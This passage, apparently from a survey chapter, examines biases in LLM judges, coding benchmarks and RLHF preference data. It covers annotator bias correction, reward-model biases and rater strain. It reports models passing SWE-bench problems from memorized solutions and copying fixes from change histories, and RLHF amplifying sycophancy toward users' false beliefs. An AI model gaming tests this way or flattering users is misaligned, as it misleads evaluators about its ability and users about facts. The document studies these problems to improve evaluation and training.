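2. Convert these probabilities into a score. With two possible verdicts, this is simply the log-odds.
3. Fit a regression that predicts human ratings from the judge's score and the features, then solve it for the scale and the effects.

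Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, using 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and about 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench. In BigGen Bench, people rated single answers against detailed rubrics. The researchers started with 47 features and merged those that were correlated.

All six judges gave length less credit than people did on both datasets. On Chatbot Arena, the effect for GPT-4.1 was −0.54 per standard deviation of the length difference. If GPT-4.1 rates two answers equally and one is longer by one standard deviation, people would choose the longer one about 63 percent of the time (assuming a scale of 1 and ignoring ties). The judges on Chatbot Arena also gave less credit than people did for creative and engaging answers, and more for bold text.

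Bridge uses human ratings as its reference, so a negative effect for length means that an LLM judge rewards length less than people do. The judge may still favour long answers. If people give 3 extra points for length and a judge gives 1, for example, Bridge reports a negative effect even though both favour length. Removing the judge's preference for length would then move its scores further from the human ratings. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether people were right to give the 3 points.

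GPT-4 Turbo, the main judge on AlpacaEval, showed the same pattern. Maia Polo and colleagues think their findings differ from those of Dubois and colleagues because they analysed individual answers, whereas the earlier work aggregated results by system. They consider their approach more direct, but their data are also observational, so an unmeasured feature correlated with length could explain part of the effect.

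The differences may also depend on the subject. None was statistically significant on technical questions alone, although the smaller sample made differences harder to detect.

Evaluators who mainly want better predictions of human ratings can get most of the gain from basic calibration, though adding features can improve predictions further. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, Bridge improved on the judges' raw verdicts on both datasets. An ordinary logistic regression did about as well as Bridge on Chatbot Arena but worse on BigGen Bench.

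### Test suites that reject correct code

A grading program's mistakes can distort a score even though the program applies the same rule to every system and doesn't judge style. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the existing code, but not the tests. Its change counts as a success only if every test passes.

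Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500, each by at least six engineers. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that the description does not mention | 35.5% |
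| Tests check for extra functions that the description does not ask for | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers only one of three bugs that the original programmers fixed together, but the tests check all three.

OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 problems it audited, or 59.4 percent. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tests are one reason a model fails. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. The real share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362. It would be particularly likely to miss tests that accept wrong solutions, since problems with such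 tests look solved.

If nobody could pass those 82 problems, the maximum possible score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier. The remaining room for improvement may therefore have been less than 3 points, rather than the 19 points implied by a maximum of 100 percent.

But a model can exceed this ceiling by guessing the hidden requirement or remembering it from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and correctly identified the software version that introduced it. All the models OpenAI tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce details of some problems or solutions.

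Memorization can change a model's ranking as well as its score. Suppose two models each solve 376 of the 418 sound problems in a 500-problem benchmark, or 75.2 percent of the total. If one also passes 31 faulty problems from memory, it scores 81.4 percent and leads by 6.2 points, although the two are equally good at programming.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of these (27.4 percent of all tasks), and a separate review by five engineers per task found faults in 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

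The best models still passed 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent are broken, the sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least 10 points came from broken ones. Some faults make a task easier to pass. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks was tests that check too little and so accept incomplete solutions. A broken task may therefore raise or lower a score, so 70 percent isn't a reliable ceiling.

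Models can also pass without solving the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

Removing the broken tasks and rescoring every model would fix the known faults, but the choice of tasks to inspect can introduce bias. An audit that starts from one model's failures mostly finds tests that were unfair to that model. If the model's developer then deletes those tasks, its score rises more than other models' scores. Auditing a random sample of tasks, and checking passes as well as failures, avoids this bias.

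## Effects on preference data and the models trained on it

Developers also use grades to train models, so a grader's bias can change how a model behaves as well as where it ranks. The training data usually consists of preference pairs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical record as a prompt, the answer the grader preferred and the one they rejected. Such a record does not show why the grader preferred one answer to the other.

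### From preference pairs to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two steps. The developer first trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry formula applies here as it does on leaderboards, but with a reward for each answer in place of a score for each system:

log-odds that the first answer wins = first answer's reward − second answer's reward

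Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

The developer then trains the policy, which is the language model that writes the answers, to earn high rewards. A penalty of strength β keeps it close to the reference policy, the same model before this step. If training works perfectly, the odds that the policy writes the first answer rather than the second become

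new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the pairs, without a reward model. It solves this equation for the reward difference, which is β times the change in the policy's log-odds, and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both methods treat every choice as evidence of quality.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer. Annotator A has a length bias of 1 on the log-odds scale and picks the longer answer 73 percent of the time. Annotator B has no bias and picks it 50 percent of the time. If each casts half the votes, the longer answer gets 61.5 percent, and the fitted reward difference is log(0.615/0.385), or 0.47. The fitted difference would be the same if both annotators were unbiased and the longer answer were better by 0.47.

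If the reference policy writes the two answers equally often, perfect training has this effect:

| β | Odds of the longer answer multiplied by | Share of longer answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 61.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 99% |

When the penalty coefficient β is 1, the policy writes the longer answer as often as the annotators chose it. With a weaker penalty, it almost always writes the longer answer, even though the annotators only mildly preferred it.

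### A bias coefficient for each annotator

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add each annotator's bias to the formula:

log-odds that the first answer wins = reward difference + annotator's bias × attribute difference

Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) estimates the biases while it trains the policy. The developer has to name the attribute, such as length. Length is coded as 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, so the bias term disappears when both answers are long or both are short.

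The bias term changes how much each vote affects the policy's training. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Once A's bias is set at 1, A's votes for the longer answer start with a weight of 0.27 and votes for the shorter one with a weight of 0.73. A casts 73 percent of votes for the longer answer and 27 percent for the shorter, so the pulls in each direction cancel and A's votes stop making the policy's answers longer.

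This works only if the estimate of A's bias is right, and the votes alone do not determine it. All of these explanations predict that A picks the longer answer 73 percent of the time and B 50 percent:

| Quality advantage of the longer answer | A's bias | B's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the first row, A overvalues length, while in the last, A judges correctly and B undervalues length. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if shared comparisons link the annotators, the votes determine the differences between their biases but not the average bias. Similarly, the Rasch model cannot identify a severity that all raters share.

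The problem is worse without annotator names, because a 61.5 percent win rate could come from A and B or from two annotators who both have a bias of 0.47. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers, so pairwise choices are not enough.

Adding length-matched pairs does not identify the shared bias either. Comparing answers of the same length shows which is better without any influence from length bias. But these comparisons would stay the same if the quality of every long answer rose by the same amount, so they cannot show whether long answers are better than short ones. They can help identify the bias if we make a further assumption, for example that correctness adds the same amount to quality at any length and that length itself adds nothing.

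Outside labels do determine the level of bias. If the developer knows from other evidence that B is unbiased, only the first row of the table remains possible. Pairs of known quality would also work, such as an answer and the same answer with useless filler added. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using annotators known to be unbiased but leave this for future work.

### Results on planted and real biases

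Without outside labels, BA-DPO cannot determine the annotators' average bias from the data, so it relies on a default. Training starts from the reference policy with all biases set to zero, and in the experiments the annotators' shared preference for an attribute went mostly into the bias coefficients instead of the policy. The trained policy therefore shows the attribute about as often as the reference policy did. This default is wrong for a developer who thinks the reference policy is already too wordy.

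Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method on biases they had planted. They took 7,177 pairs of answers and signed each answer with a first name that published studies associate with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators, four per pair, then voted with an average bias of about 1 toward woman-coded names and toward Black-coded names. These are the probabilities that the trained models sign with such a name, using one bias coefficient per attribute for all annotators:

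| Model and type of name | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, woman-coded | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Black-coded | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, woman-coded | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Black-coded | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |

BA-DPO removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift, and a separate reward model scored its answers about as highly as DPO's once the signatures were gone. However, the test favours the method because the simulated annotators voted according to the formula that BA-DPO assumes, and a name in a signature has no effect on quality.

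Estimating a separate bias for each annotator produced almost the same policies as estimating a single coefficient, because a policy receives no information about who voted and can learn only the average bias. The separate estimates were useful for auditing the annotators, since they correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 for the gender-coded names and 0.98 for the race-coded ones. One third of the annotators leaned against Black-coded names, and the single coefficient predicted their votes on that attribute no better than chance.

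The second test used MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 real annotators judged 10,461 comparisons, with four annotators per comparison. Ferrara and colleagues dropped the 26 percent of judgments that were ties and called an answer long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer. DPO lengthened the 0.5B model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens and the 8B model's from 310 to 378. BA-DPO removed about half of each increase.

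Removing half of the added length may or may not be the right amount, since some long answers deserve to win. Ferrara and colleagues also checked how well each policy's implied rewards predicted votes on new pairs. A policy that has learned a length bias predicts votes better when the answers differ in length than when they don't. With DPO, this advantage was 13 percentage points for the small model and 9 for the large one, and BA-DPO reduced it to between 0 and 5. An existing length correction, R-DPO, removed 77 to 89 percent of the added length but made the advantage negative, so its policies had started to favour short answers too strongly.

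A developer can also set a target for the attribute. Ferrara and colleagues retrained the small DPO model on its own answers, without new annotations, using an offset chosen to make each type of name equally likely. Woman-coded signatures fell from 96 to 50 percent and Black-coded ones from 99 to 47 percent. Length is harder to handle this way because it has no natural target comparable to an even split of names.

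### How small biases grow

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) shows that a reward model can acquire a preference from very little biased data. The experiment added pairs in which only the preferred answer contained a list. These pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data, yet the reward model's preference for answers with lists rose from 51 to 77.5 percent. The paper also found that deleting every training example with a given format did not fully remove the bias.

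A reward model can learn such a preference even if its training goes as planned. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts from the premise that surface features do predict which answer won in the training data. It proposes estimating how each pair affects the bias, then retraining with different weights on the pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measures the resulting errors by comparing the model's choices with people's on pairs of answers that isolate one feature at a time. Its analysis of popular training data suggests that standard RLHF magnifies small irregularities in the data.

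Whether training the policy amplifies the bias depends on the answers the policy tends to write. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study answers that endorse a belief the user has expressed. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers endorse a user's false belief. A small amount of training makes those answers more common if their average reward is higher than that of the other 70 percent, and less common if it is lower. In the paper's experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration. The proposed correction subtracts from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

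Training does not always amplify a preference in the votes, though. MultiPref's annotators favoured long answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally, with log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98. DPO made the small model's answers a third longer, but it raised the share with Markdown only from 58 to 62 percent, which is within the variation between runs. A developer therefore cannot predict a bias's effect on the trained model from its size in the labels alone, and has to measure that effect in the model's answers.

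### When removing one bias strengthens another

R-DPO also shows that correcting one bias can increase another. At its published strength, it cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown to 70 percent, compared with 62 percent under DPO. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that this is a general risk. Features such as length, formatting and confidence correlate with quality and with each other, so a policy that can no longer gain reward through one may gain it through another.

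They tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the scores, from which they subtracted a length penalty:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × number of tokens / 100

They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs each. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the results changed as follows:

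| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

AUROC here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so anyone who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

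It is less clear from the experiment how this happened. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging, which makes answers longer and which reward models tend to score poorly. But the rise in confidence was small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts, in which case part of the loss came from the penalty itself and not from a new bias.

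They also looked for a link between length and flattery in 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could favour them, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss such failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same test results can accompany a successful correction, a substituted bias or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Which of these occurs depends on the answers the trained policy writes, and the fixed set may not contain them.

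A published length correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across answers to many prompts. That average can mislead, because a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger correlation with length than before.

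Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve measured an improvement in the policy's answers but did not adequately track other biases. They recommend using the corrected reward to train, or select answers from, at least two different starting models, then reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Even this can rule out substitution only among the features measured.

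### Biases that remain in reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent. To isolate the effect of length, they wrote two correct answers to each school maths problem, one averaging 171 words and the other 477, and compared both with an incorrect answer of 184 words. The oldest reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several of the newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, chose the correct answer less often when it was long and sometimes preferred a concise incorrect answer.

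All five reward models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". They were sensitive to the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice list. Their rewards correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's writing. The correlation was about 0.1 on average but 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. This may be related to preference leakage.

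Their correction works on the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before it outputs a reward. For length, it has three steps:

1. Average the activations for long correct answers, and do the same for concise ones.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction in which length changes the activations.
3. Remove the part of each new answer's activations that lies in that direction, then compute the reward.

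Fein and colleagues tested the length correction by having each reward model pick the best of 64 answers. On a set of maths problems, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. They did not train a policy with the corrected rewards, so these results do not rule out the substitution seen in the GRPO experiment.

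A full correction can also remove useful information. For one reward model, removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, the same correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength correction left it unchanged.

The correction did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models agreed with it 24 to 63 percent of the time. Reducing this agreement also made the models agree less with users who were right, or caused other problems. This is probably because the activations that represent agreement with a user also carry information about correctness.

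### Raters whose state changes

The corrections above treat each annotator's bias as constant, but human standards can drift during a job. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material could change what annotators prefer. They suggest that strained annotators might favour answers that immediately acknowledge emotions and offer unconditional validation before any advice. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

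This is a hypothesis, and the paper's numbers are illustrative. If 20 percent of judgments come from annotators under strain, and those annotators are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, the overall rate of choosing it rises by 3 points, for example from 50 to 53 percent. That increase adds 0.12 to the fitted reward difference. With a β of 0.1, perfect training would multiply the odds of the validating answer by exp(0.12/0.1), or 3.3, and raise its share from 50 to 77 percent.

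Averaging would not remove this 3-point shift, and correlation between the annotators' states would make it harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference data.

The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that little is known about strain among people who compare model answers, or about whether it changes their choices. They plan to measure emotional language in three versions of one public model. This could test only the measuring method, since a model might validate users' feelings because its developer wanted it to.

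### What preference datasets must record

Testing the hypothesis requires data about the annotators. Suppose they choose the validating answer 50 percent of the time in their first hour of work and 56 percent in their fourth. They may have changed, or the later prompts may have been more distressing, so that validation suited them better. It is also possible that different people work long shifts. A dataset needs these fields to distinguish between the explanations:

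| Field | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Annotator | Comparing the same person's choices over time |
| Time of each judgment | Measuring time on task and breaks |
| Order of the items | Finding out what the annotator saw just before |
| Prompt and both answers | Comparing similar material early and late |
| Versions of the rubric and the models | Ruling out changes in the instructions or the answers |

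Preference data must record each judgment separately, with at least its annotator, time and order, because a majority vote hides these details. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, public datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify annotators, and they usually lack information about workload and earlier assignments. An annotator's earlier content moderation work for the same contractor would not appear in the preference data.

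A shift in preferences with exposure to distressing prompts, after accounting for topic, model version and rubric, would support the hypothesis, while stable preferences would count against it. Showing the same pairs early and late, in random order, would give a cleaner test. Detecting a rise from 50 to 53 percent with 80 percent probability takes about 4,400 independent judgments in each period, so a small project would probably miss an effect of the size in the example.

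*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to estimate how strongly annotators prefer an answer, since people tend to decide faster when the choice is clear. Some people are faster than others, so the method compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's judgments. Without annotator IDs, response times would mix strength of preference with personal speed. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83 percent as much data.

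Records that identify annotators also create risks for them. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating both the identifiers and the estimated biases as personal data. A consistent pseudonym for each person is enough to track changes without publishing names.
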